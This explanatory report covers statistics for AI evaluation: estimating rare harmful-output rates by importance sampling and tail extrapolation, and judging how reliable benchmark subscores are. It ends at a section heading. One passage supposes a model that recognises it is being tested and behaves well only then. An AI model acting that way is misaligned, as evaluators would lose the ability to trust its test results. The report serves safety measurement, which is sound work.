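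The audit covers only the size of each suite. Kaur assumes the failure rates and applies the same ones to every suite. Two of the eight suites don't measure harmful output, because XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Regardless of these details, suites with a few hundred to a few thousand items can rule out failure rates of around 1%, but not rates of 1 in 10,000.

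Evaluators can get stronger evidence by adding runs or by using a test whose results differ more between unsafe and acceptable models. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a thorough search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean search then cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at an elevated rate of 0.1%. If the search instead found a failure in 85% of acceptable models, a clean search would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To measure how often a search finds a failure in unsafe models, an evaluator needs a reference model known to have the failure, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a measurement.

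### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A failure count treats all clean runs the same, although some queries come much closer to causing a failure than others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

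Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one among many more queries. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw the test queries from the same distribution as the future ones, and estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*. If the behaviour is one exact output, the model's own word probabilities give *p* directly. Otherwise, one has to sample many outputs per query.
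2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for ψ. Only about one query in *n* should score higher, so converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

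The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So most forecasts were useful, but some were badly wrong, perhaps because each depends on only ten queries. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler one, so it is safer to use. The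 tests covered extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, still far short of the billions of queries that a deployed model may receive.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare failure by making the failure more common, counting how often it occurs, and correcting for the increase. Suppose a model gives a harmful output once in 10,000 runs. A test of 500 runs would have a 95% chance of showing no failures. If a modified copy gives the same output once in 10 runs, the original is 1,000 times less likely to produce it, so each failure by the copy counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. In 500 runs the copy fails about 50 times, which counts as 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 gives the original's rate of 1 in 10,000.

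In general, one draws *k* outputs *xᵢ* from the copy and calculates

estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *p* and *q* are the output's probabilities under the original and the copy. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every failure the original can.

Angell and colleagues make a range of modified copies and use a tenth of the queries to choose the one whose failures best match the original's. To keep the correction weights small, they can mix the copy's word probabilities with the original's or let the original finish an output that the copy began. They then draw 1,000 outputs per query, have another model judge each one, and apply the formula. The results generally agreed with estimates from plain sampling that used 10 to 20 times as many runs. The gain was larger for rarer behaviours.

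But the check is weak where failures are rarest. Its reference values came from 10,000 plain runs per query. If a query fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000, that many runs would produce only one failure on average, and the exact 95% interval for one failure in 10,000 runs is 0.00025% to 0.056%. Angell and colleagues also left queries with no failures in 10,000 runs out of the query-by-query comparison, so that comparison doesn't show how well the method works when no failure is observed.

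The method can also fail without warning. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that a copy may produce one kind of failure often and another hardly ever. The estimate is then too low until it includes a failure of the second kind, whose huge weight makes it too high. Yang and colleagues train the copy to avoid this and test it on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities of 1 in 10 million or less, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. But their two models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events in this family were the appearance of particular words or word fragments, not harmful acts.

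In tests on very small models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that even methods that search for inputs that cause a rare output often find none and return an estimate of exactly zero. The paper also finds that the best method depends on which kind of error matters more, so a method that tends to overestimate can be the better choice if missing a real failure is much worse than a false alarm.

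Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these requirements in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model, so they need no modified copy, and they keep moving the sampling budget towards unfinished outputs that look likely to end in failure.

Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model's word probabilities before and after safety training, then reverse the change until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model along a line on a logarithmic scale. In one of their examples, 2,000 runs of each version typically produce no failures, so plain sampling would need a few hundred thousand runs to show whether the training helped. With up to about 1,000 graded runs, plus a scan that needs no grading, their method estimates rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of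 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates.

### Sampling where failures concentrate

The chance of failure also varies from input to input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) created about 100,000 versions of each school mathematics problem by changing the names and numbers. They took the majority answer from several runs on each version. About 82% of one model's failures on a juggling problem came from versions with the fraction 2/7.

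They use the cross-entropy method to learn where the failures are. It starts by drawing every name and number with equal probability. After each of ten rounds, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures. It then mixes the result with the original uniform distribution so that every version remains possible. Finally, it corrects the count with the kind of weights used in importance sampling.

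The method's gain over uniform sampling ranged from almost nothing to a factor of 156, where it needed 1/156 as many samples for an equally narrow interval. The factor of 156 is an outlier from one model on one problem, and no other model or problem gave a gain above about 17. Gains were largest when failures were rare and concentrated. The method helped very little for a model that failed 2.6% of the time on one problem.

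The estimates can separate models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one problem, three models all had accuracies above 99.9%, but their estimated failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%.

The method needs at least one failure to start, though. If a round has none, the probabilities don't change, and if no round has any, the method is plain counting. Where Kim and colleagues saw no failures in a million samples, they reported the exact 99% interval, from 0 to 0.00053%.

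*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) starts from runs with no unsafe output. It uses survival analysis, which medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive when a study ends, to set a lower bound for each prompt on how many outputs a model will produce before the first unsafe one. The bound has a guaranteed level of coverage.

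### What none of these methods covers

All of these methods estimate failure rates for the inputs that the evaluator chose, or for others from the same source. Kaur notes that a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless one assumes something about how the test inputs relate to deployment inputs. On one measure of similarity, prompts from two safety benchmarks scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with 9,089 real user queries. Those queries were ordinary, so the scores don't show how similar the benchmarks are to real misuse. Small changes to an input can also greatly change the failure rate. When Angell and colleagues had harmful requests reworded without any attempt to trick the model, one model's estimated chance of a harmful answer to one request rose from zero to 14%.

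Dependence between runs is a separate problem, and repeated runs can't replace new items here either. After 300 clean runs on each of ten prompts, the rule of three bounds a model's average failure rate on those prompts at 0.1%, but the model could still fail regularly on up to 26% of the prompts in the wider population. Runs on different prompts can also be linked. In the worst case, a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well throughout, so more runs add almost no information about how it behaves elsewhere.

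The third problem is grader error. If the grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe answers to a request. This could explain part of the increase that Angell and colleagues found with repeated sampling. A grader can also miss failures. If it catches only 60% of them, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.6*n*), so 300 clean runs give a bound of 1.7% instead of 1%. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of clean runs can bound how often that kind occurs.

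## How is the reliability of a subscore estimated?

A standard error describes how far a model's score may be from its true value. It doesn't show whether the score can distinguish between models, because that also depends on how much their true scores differ. A standard error of five points matters little if true scores range from 10% to 90%, but if they all lie between 48% and 52%, the ranking mostly reflects chance.

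Reliability takes both into account. In classical test theory, which comes from educational measurement, an observed score is the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is what a model would average over endless equivalent tests. Across a set of models,

reliability = (variance of true scores) / (variance of observed scores)

A reliability of 0.9 means that 90% of the variance in the observed scores comes from real differences between the models. The other 10% is error, so one can also convert a reliability into an error bar:

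standard error of measurement = (standard deviation of observed scores) × √(1 − reliability)

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a benchmark with a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error of measurement is about 1.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.2 points on either side of a score.

This error is usually smaller than the standard error of a model's generalized accuracy. If all models answer the same items, an unusually hard set of items lowers every score. This shared drop is an error in each model's estimated accuracy, but it hardly affects the ranking, so most reliability coefficients exclude it.

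High reliability also doesn't show that a test measures the right thing. If some models saw the questions in training, their scores could be very consistent but reflect only memorisation.

### Why similar models lower the reliability

Suppose a test has a standard error of measurement of 3 points. In a mixed set of old and new models, true scores might have a standard deviation of 9 points, which gives a reliability of 81/(81 + 9) = 0.90. In a set of frontier models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the reliability is 9/(9 + 9) = 0.50. Individual scores are equally precise in both sets, but the frontier models are harder to tell apart because their true scores are closer together.

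Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found this effect in benchmarks with language-model judges. In one experiment, judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On 24 questions with one judge, the reliability was 0.94 when the system's answer came first and 0.91 when the baseline's did. Without the systems from 2023, both figures fell to 0.86, but these values are rough because only nine systems remained.

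The effect was larger when judges gave each answer a score from 0 to 5. Differences between systems accounted for about 4% to 19% of the variance in scores, depending on the question set. Among ten frontier models, they accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% on three of the four sets.

Frontier models can also be hard to separate because the items are too easy for them. If a model has a chance *P* of answering an item correctly, the item provides *P*(1 − *P*) units of statistical information about its ability in the simplest model of test responses. This is 0.25 at *P* = 50% but only 0.09 at 90%. Stanford AIMS Lab defines the reliability at a given level of ability as

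reliability = 1 − 1 / (total information × variance of abilities)

With 18 items and an ability variance of 1, the reliability is 0.78 for a model that has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly and 0.38 for one that has a 90% chance. At 95%, the formula gives a negative number because the error variance is larger than the ability variance.

Even a hard test can measure the strongest models less precisely. Sharma and colleagues found that Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was most precise near the ability of a typical model in their sample. Precision dropped sharply at the level that only the strongest two or three models had reached.

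### Split-half reliability and coefficient alpha

Nobody can observe true scores, so evaluators have to estimate reliability from how observed scores vary together. If two equivalent tests have independent errors, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability of each test. Evaluators seldom have two equivalent tests, but they can split one test in half.

**Split-half reliability** is the correlation, across models, between scores on the two halves, corrected for length. The correction is necessary because each half has only half the items and is therefore noisier than the full test. If *r* is the correlation between the halves,

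reliability of the full test = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

This is a special case of the **Spearman-Brown formula**, which predicts the reliability of a test after one makes it *K* times as long. If the original reliability is ρ,

new reliability = *K*ρ / ( 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ )

The formula follows from how true scores and errors add up. With *K* times as many equivalent items, the variance of the true total grows by a factor of *K*², because true differences add without cancelling. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of their total grows only by a factor of *K*. The ratio of true variance to error variance therefore grows in proportion to the number of items.

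*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) tested 20 models on a six-track benchmark of how well they monitor their own answers. Scores on three of the tracks had a correlation of 0.51 with scores on the other three. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this correlation to a reliability of 0.68.

There are ten ways to split six tracks into two halves, though, and each can give a different answer. **Coefficient alpha**, or Cronbach's alpha, in effect averages over all the splits. For right-or-wrong items it is also known as KR-20, short for Kuder-Richardson formula 20:

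α = *n*/(*n* − 1) × ( 1 − Σ *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*) / *s*² )

Here *n* is the number of items, *pⱼ* is the share of models that get item *j* right, and *s*² is the variance of the models' total numbers of right answers. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances and α would be zero. When models that get one item right also tend to get others right, the totals spread out more and α rises.

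For example, suppose a subscore has 18 items and each item is answered correctly by 13% of models. The item variances add up to 18 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 2.04. If the models' total scores have a standard deviation of 2 right answers, their variance is 4 and α is 0.52.

The self-monitoring benchmark has an α of 0.54, well below its split-half value of 0.68, which suggests that the chosen split was favourable. The paper argues that theory predicts a moderate α, because self-monitoring is partly specific to each domain. That may be right, but α can't confirm it, because six precise tracks that measure different abilities could produce the same value as six noisy tracks that measure one ability. Telling these cases apart requires a separate reliability estimate for each track.

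Alpha also tends to be too low when some items separate strong models from weak ones much better than others do. Stanford AIMS Lab prefers McDonald's omega for such tests. Omega gives each item a loading λ, which measures how strongly the item depends on the common ability, and a noise variance ψ. With the variance of the ability set to 1,

ω = (Σλ)² / ( (Σλ)² + Σψ )

But one must estimate a loading for every item, which is difficult with only a few dozen models.

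Repeated runs can't substitute for items here either. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.744 between runs on the same coding problem. So if one half of the data contains the first run on each item and the other half contains the second, a high correlation between the halves shows only that the model performs similarly when it repeats the same items.

### From 428 questions to 18

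Sharma and colleagues report a split-half reliability of 0.96 for the 428 multiple-choice HLE questions, based on 29 models. The Spearman-Brown formula can also shorten a test, so it can estimate the reliability of each subject. Engineering has 18 questions, so *K* = 18/428 = 0.042 and

reliability = (0.042 × 0.96) / (1 − 0.958 × 0.96) = 0.50

The table gives this calculation for other subjects. The last column assumes a group of models whose true scores are half as spread out, with the same amount of error. All the subject figures are calculated from the single value of 0.96, not measured.

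| Questions | Number | Reliability for the 29 models | Reliability if true scores are half as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 428 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics | 78 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Humanities and social science | 71 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Physics | 26 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Chemistry | 22 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Engineering | 18 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

So a total score can be very reliable while half the variance in one of its subscores is noise. The 29 models range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Opus 4.7. The last column is probably closer to what someone choosing between current models would face. The engineering subscore would need about 72 questions to reach a reliability of 0.8 in the mixed set.

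The calculation treats 0.96 as the reliability of the full test. If 0.96 is instead the uncorrected correlation between halves, the estimated reliabilities rise to 0.90 for mathematics and 0.67 for engineering.

It also assumes that the questions in each subject are equivalent to the rest, which is doubtful for engineering. Median discrimination, a measure of how sharply a question separates stronger models from weaker ones, was 0.77 for engineering questions and 1.49 for all questions. The reliability of the engineering subscore across the whole sample is therefore probably below 0.50. But 69% of the information from these difficult questions is about models of above-average ability, so they may be relatively more useful for separating the strongest models.

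### How noise weakens correlations

People often correlate subscores to find out whether two categories measure different abilities. Noise makes the correlation too low. If the errors in two subscores are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose that mathematics and engineering ability are perfectly correlated. If their subscores have reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.50, the subscores would correlate at only about 0.64. The shortfall from 1 comes entirely from noise, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that engineering requires a partly separate skill.

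Sharma and colleagues used simulated data in which a single ability determined every answer. They ranked the models by accuracy in each subject and calculated the correlation between rankings for all 28 pairs of subjects. The median correlation averaged 0.68, but would have been 1 without noise. In the real data it was 0.43, so noise explains much of the disagreement between subjects but perhaps not all of it.

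**Disattenuation** reverses the effect by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two subscores' reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.50 between mathematics and engineering would become 0.50/0.64 = 0.78.

Chance alone can push a corrected correlation above 1, although no true correlation can exceed 1. If the true correlation is 1 and the expected observed value is 0.64, 95% of samples of 29 models would give observed values between about 0.36 and 0.81. The corrected range is 0.56 to 1.27, and roughly half of all samples would give a corrected value above 1.

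Correction also goes too far when the estimated reliability is too low, because it then divides by too small a number. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem when comparing correlations between psychological scales in humans and in language models. Some of the human subscales had only two items, for which α is unstable and often too low, so the correction raised the human correlations too much. A further analysis therefore used only subscales with an α of at least 0.80, and its results were in line with those for full scales.

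Linked errors, which affect several subjects at once, can also inflate the corrected correlations between subscores. About 8% of the responses that Sharma and colleagues first collected had no usable answer, mostly because of empty outputs and technical failures. If they had kept the models with many such gaps and marked the gaps as wrong, those models could have looked weak in several subjects at once. This would have raised the observed correlations, and the correction would have raised them further.

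A corrected correlation above 1 is compatible with a true correlation of 1 or lower. When subscores are based on few items, the interval around the corrected value is usually too wide to show whether two abilities are distinct.

### Several sources of noise at once

Coefficient alpha puts all noise into a single error term. **Generalizability theory**, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides it by source, such as items, prompts, graders and runs. For *m* models scored by graders on several items, with repeated runs,

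reliability = σ²ₘ / ( σ²ₘ + A/*nᵢ* + B/*n_g* + C/(*nᵢn_g*) + D/(*nᵢn_gnᵣ*) )

σ²ₘ is the variance of the models' true scores, and *nᵢ*, *n_g* and *nᵣ* are the numbers of items, graders and runs. A measures how much models differ in which items they find hard. B measures how much graders disagree about which models are better. C covers disagreements about particular models on particular items, and D is the variation between runs. Different prompts would add terms of the same kind.

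A grader who gives every model a low score adds nothing to this formula, because the ranking stays the same. The scores themselves do change, so a ranking can be more reliable than the scores it is based on.

An evaluator first runs a generalizability study (G-study), a pilot in which several graders score the same models on the same items, to estimate the variances. The evaluator then runs a decision study (D-study), putting different numbers of items, graders and runs into the formula to find a design that is reliable enough.

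Anand's results for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, can serve as a worked example. Language-model judges scored the answers of 38 systems using the benchmark's own instructions. If the variance between systems is set to 1, the published reliabilities imply that B is about 0.253 and that A, C and D add up to about 6.2. For one judge and one run,

reliability = 1 / (1 + 0.253 + 6.2/*nᵢ*)

| Questions | Reliability with one judge |
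|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 18 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.69 |
| 77 | 0.75 |
| 209 | 0.78 |
| unlimited | 0.798 |

The first 20 or 30 questions raise the reliability a lot. After that, the main source of error is the judge's own preferences among systems, which more questions can't average out. Adding a second judge on 30 questions brings the reliability to 0.75, as much as adding 47 questions would with one judge. Three judges with three runs each bring it to 0.80, which one judge can't reach with any number of questions.

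The limit also depends on which judges are eligible. Anand found a limit of 0.60 for a panel of nine judges with a more general scoring guide. Excluding three judges that had been included as tests, one of them deliberately weak, raised the limit to 0.80.

For AI agents, the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and turns its outputs into actions, can matter as much as a judge does. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine agent benchmarks with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models alone, with the scaffold treated as a source of noise.

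Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, had the lowest reliability, 0.148, despite its 300 tasks. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.153. CORE-Bench Hard had just 45 tasks but was among the most reliable, because the models ranked similarly across its scaffolds. Adding tasks alone would not raise reliability by more than about 0.10 on any benchmark.

These figures are uncertain, since each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Even so, the figures show that the number of items can be a poor guide to reliability. A subscore on 45 tasks may rank models better than one on 300 if the larger set was run in a way that favours some models.

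Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of one, would raise the reliability of an overall ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. But it would leave fewer tasks for each subscore.

Automated evaluation makes such trade-offs easier to act on. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that when graders are language models, items, prompt variants and repeated runs all use model calls. An evaluator can therefore choose among them within one computing budget. The paper recommends using the results as a diagnosis rather than a fixed rule, because they depend on the prompts and judges in the pilot.

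### A decomposition of over 4,000 leaderboard models

The largest study of this kind, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), used more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. It divided the variance in scores among the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the model, the model's architecture, and its deployment type, which covers choices such as fine-tuning for chat.

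| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor | 9% |
| Architecture | 4% |
| Deployment type | 2% |
| Combinations of these | 27% |
| Residual | 15% |

The benchmark share mostly shows that some benchmarks are harder than others, which doesn't change the ranking of models evaluated on all six. Of the remaining 57%, contributors account for about a sixth and the residual for about a quarter.

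Some of the contributor share of the variance reflects real differences in ability, because contributors differ in their training data, computing power and tuning methods. This variance is noise for someone comparing architectures, but not for someone choosing a model.

The study decomposes each model's score on a whole benchmark, so it can't separate the effects of items or runs, and therefore gives no reliability for a subscore within a benchmark. Its main lesson for subscores is that an apparent effect of architecture may come from who trained the model.

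Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by an estimate of general ability that takes these sources of variance into account. About 90% of the models in the top tenth of the leaderboard stayed there, but only one stayed in the top 1%. This fits the rule that reliability is lowest among similar models, though some of the change may have occurred because general ability is not the same as an average over six benchmarks.

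### Why AI data make reliability hard to estimate

Educational tests often have thousands of students and a few dozen items, while AI evaluations tend to have the reverse. With 20 models, the self-monitoring benchmark's split-half correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.78. After the Spearman-Brown correction, the interval for its reliability is 0.16 to 0.87. HLE's total score has a reliability of 0.96, with an interval of about 0.91 to 0.98 based on 29 models. For the 18 engineering questions, the interval widens to 0.31 to 0.69.

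The variance between systems is the hardest part of reliability to estimate. Anand could estimate the smallest detectable difference between two systems to within about 7%, because it depends only on the error variance, but the interval for the variance between systems was more than 100% of the estimate. Anand therefore treats the detectable difference as the main result and gives reliability only as an interval.

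Even these intervals are too narrow if the models are related. Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned copies or mergers of a few base models, and Hardy and colleagues warn that counting them as independent overstates precision and biases the results towards the largest families. Sharma and colleagues started with 37 models, including 12 from OpenAI and three versions of Claude Opus.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines what happens when a developer tests many variants of a model and publishes only the best. Because the variants fail on largely the same items, 27 of them needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent models, depending on how similar the variants were. Relatedness may not reduce the number of independent models behind a reliability estimate by the same amount, but that number is still smaller than the number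 of models listed.

A reliability estimate applies only to models like those used to compute it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports alphas of 0.93 to 0.97 for its four scales, and nearly the same values on a separate set of runs. The paper notes that stability over repeated runs of the same 25 models doesn't show that the scales would work on new ones. Evaluators therefore need to re-estimate reliability as models improve.

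Related items cause the opposite error and make a test look more reliable than it is. If different wordings of the same AIR-Bench 2024 request end up in different halves, the two halves will agree almost perfectly, no matter which requests the designers chose. If a single request has a reliability of 0.10 as a measure of how a model handles a risk, the six requests in a typical category together have a reliability of 0.40, even if the split-half value is close to 1. Keeping all wordings of a request in the same half prevents this error.

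Some related items are harder to spot because their benchmark labels don't show the connection. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of leaderboard items that models tended to get right or wrong together, even after accounting for general ability and for the benchmark the items came from.

Caching can also hide noise. When Anand first ran each judgment three times, 99.8% of the repeats were identical, character for character. The service that passed requests to the models had stored the first answer and was returning it again, so the variance between runs appeared to be zero. The mistake showed only in the response identifiers in the logs.

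## Does a subscore add anything to the total score?

A reliable subscore can still be redundant. If models that are good at mathematics are always equally good at physics, a separate physics score only repeats the total score. If the physics score is unreliable, the total may even be a better guide to a model's ability in physics, because it comes from many more items.

Educational testers have dealt with this problem for decades, because students and schools want a score for each topic and most tests have only a few questions per topic. They usually say a subscore has added value if it predicts its own true score better than the total score does. Shelby Haberman, a statistician at Educational Testing Service, turned this standard into a simple calculation in 2008. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011) explain the calculation in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*.

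### Haberman's test

One can estimate a person's true subscore either from the observed subscore or from the total:

estimate from the subscore = average subscore + reliability × (subscore − average subscore)

estimate from the total = average subscore + *b* × (total − average total)

The constant *b* depends on how closely the subscore and the total are related. Both estimates start from the average for that category, so they allow for some categories being harder than others.

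Sinharay and colleagues use the example of a test for prospective primary-school teachers, with 30 questions each in reading, mathematics, social studies and science. The average candidate scores 19.4 in mathematics and 78.6 in total. An imaginary candidate scores 12 in mathematics and 75 in total. The estimate of her true mathematics score is 13.1 from the subscore, using a reliability of 0.85, and 18.3 from the total, using *b* = 0.31. She is weak in mathematics by the first estimate and close to average by the second.

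Haberman's test shows which estimate is more accurate over all candidates. It uses the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate) / (variance of the true subscores)

The variance in the denominator is the error one would make by guessing the average for everybody. A PRMSE of 0 is therefore no better than that guess, and a PRMSE of 1 is perfect. Classical test theory gives both values:

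PRMSE of the subscore = reliability of the subscore

PRMSE of the total = (correlation between true subscore and true total)² × (reliability of the total)

The total loses accuracy because it includes other topics and because it has some noise of its own. The subscore has only noise to contend with, but usually much more of it. The teacher test has these values:

| Category | PRMSE of the subscore | PRMSE of the total | Added value? |
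|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

Only the mathematics subscore has added value, so 13.1 is the better estimate for the imaginary candidate. But for a candidate with an unusually low science score, the total score would be a better guide to science ability than the science subscore.

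Even a long subscore can add nothing to the total score. Sinharay and colleagues analyze a school test with 55 vocabulary questions and 18 comprehension questions. The subscores have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.59, but the total predicts the true subscores with PRMSEs of 0.87 and 0.78, so neither subscore adds value. The vocabulary questions make up most of the total, and the comprehension questions measure nearly the same ability, so the total is in effect a longer vocabulary test.

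### How many items does a subscore need?

In 2010 Sinharay applied Haberman's test to 25 tests in regular use. Sixteen had no subscore with added value, although several of the 25 reported subscores to candidates. The other nine had an average of at least 24 items per subscore, and only some of their subscores had added value. Benton (2012), in *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest*, counted the individual subscores in the same survey and found that 16 of 94 had added value, all of them with at least 20 marks.

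Sinharay also ran simulations to find out when a subscore can be expected to pass. It needed both roughly 20 items and a corrected correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85. These figures are only rough guides, because items differ in how much information they provide. Sinharay and colleagues mention a personality inventory whose 30 subscores have an average reliability of 0.75 with only eight items each. Its subscores can be this short because each covers one narrow trait, such as anxiety. A subject like science is much broader and needs more items.

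Benton, who worked for the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, derived a formula for the required reliability. Suppose a test has *k* equally long categories, each with reliability *r*, and the true scores in any two categories have a correlation of *g*. A subscore then beats the total if

*r* > ( (*k* − 1)*g*² + 2*g* − 1 ) / ( *kg* )

A subscore always passes if its reliability is at least as high as *g*. With many categories, it needs nearly that much.

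Benton estimated from 17,786 pupils that true scores in GCSE biology, chemistry and physics, which pupils in England take at about 16, correlate at about 0.9. At that correlation, each science needs about 60 marks for its subscore to add anything to the total score. In a more favourable case, a 180-mark test whose categories correlate at 0.8, each category needs about 30 marks.

The table applies the formula to a suite with eight equal categories. The values in the last column hold if each question is as informative as an average question in the 428-question HLE set, which has a reliability of 0.96.

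| True correlation between categories | Reliability needed | Questions needed per category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | about 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | about 23 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | about 39 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | about 69 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | about 158 |

These numbers are higher than Benton's because one HLE question separates the 29 models less well than one GCSE mark separates pupils. The required numbers would be even higher for frontier models, whose true scores are closer together, if the correlations stayed the same.

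### What a second test shows

Sinharay and colleagues also show what happens when people act on short subscores. They divided the mathematics and science questions of the teacher test into three short tests of similar difficulty, A, B and C. Each had ten questions per subject, and several thousand candidates had answered all the questions. The ten-question subscores had reliabilities between 0.46 and 0.60.

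On test A, 6,035 candidates scored 4 or lower in science, which put them in about the bottom quarter. A teacher would probably give them extra science lessons, but 34% of them scored above the bottom-quarter mark on test B, and 49% did on test C.

Profiles were even less stable. On test A, 384 candidates looked strong in mathematics and weak in science, with scores of 8 and 4. Only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science on test B, while 16% had equal scores and 15% did better in science. Even the 68% overstates how stable the profile was, because the average candidate also did better in mathematics (6.5 against 5.7). Among 373 candidates with the opposite profile, 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, only about half did better in science on the other two tests.

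The same data show that the total score can predict science scores better than the science subscore does. Science scores on test A had a correlation of 0.42 with science scores on test B, but 0.50 with the total score on test B, which also included ten mathematics questions.

### Why a profile is noisier than its parts

A claim that a model is "better at mathematics than at chemistry" depends on the difference between two subscores, which is usually less reliable than either. Suppose both subscores have variance *V* and reliability *r*, with a correlation of *c* between them. If their errors are independent, noise doesn't affect the covariance, so the true scores have the same covariance as the observed ones, *cV*. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

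variance of the true difference = *rV* + *rV* − 2*cV* = 2*V*(*r* − *c*)

variance of the observed difference = *V* + *V* − 2*cV* = 2*V*(1 − *c*)

Dividing the first by the second gives

reliability of the difference = ( *r* − *c* ) / ( 1 − *c* )

With *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.7, the reliability of the difference is 0.33, so two-thirds of the variance in the difference is noise, even though both subscores are fairly reliable. Subtraction removes most of what the subscores have in common, which is mostly real ability, but their error variances add.

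The next table gives the reliability of the difference for several combinations. The columns use the true correlation between the categories, *g*, so the observed correlation is *c* = *rg*.

| Reliability of each subscore | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.8 | *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The HLE engineering subscore has an estimated reliability of about 0.5. If a second subject's subscore were equally reliable and the two abilities correlated at 0.8, noise would account for 83% of the variance in the differences between the two subscores.

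Haberman concluded that existing tests would also usually have low reliability when measuring how far a candidate's true subscore lies from the value that the true total predicts.

### The subjects of Humanity's Last Exam

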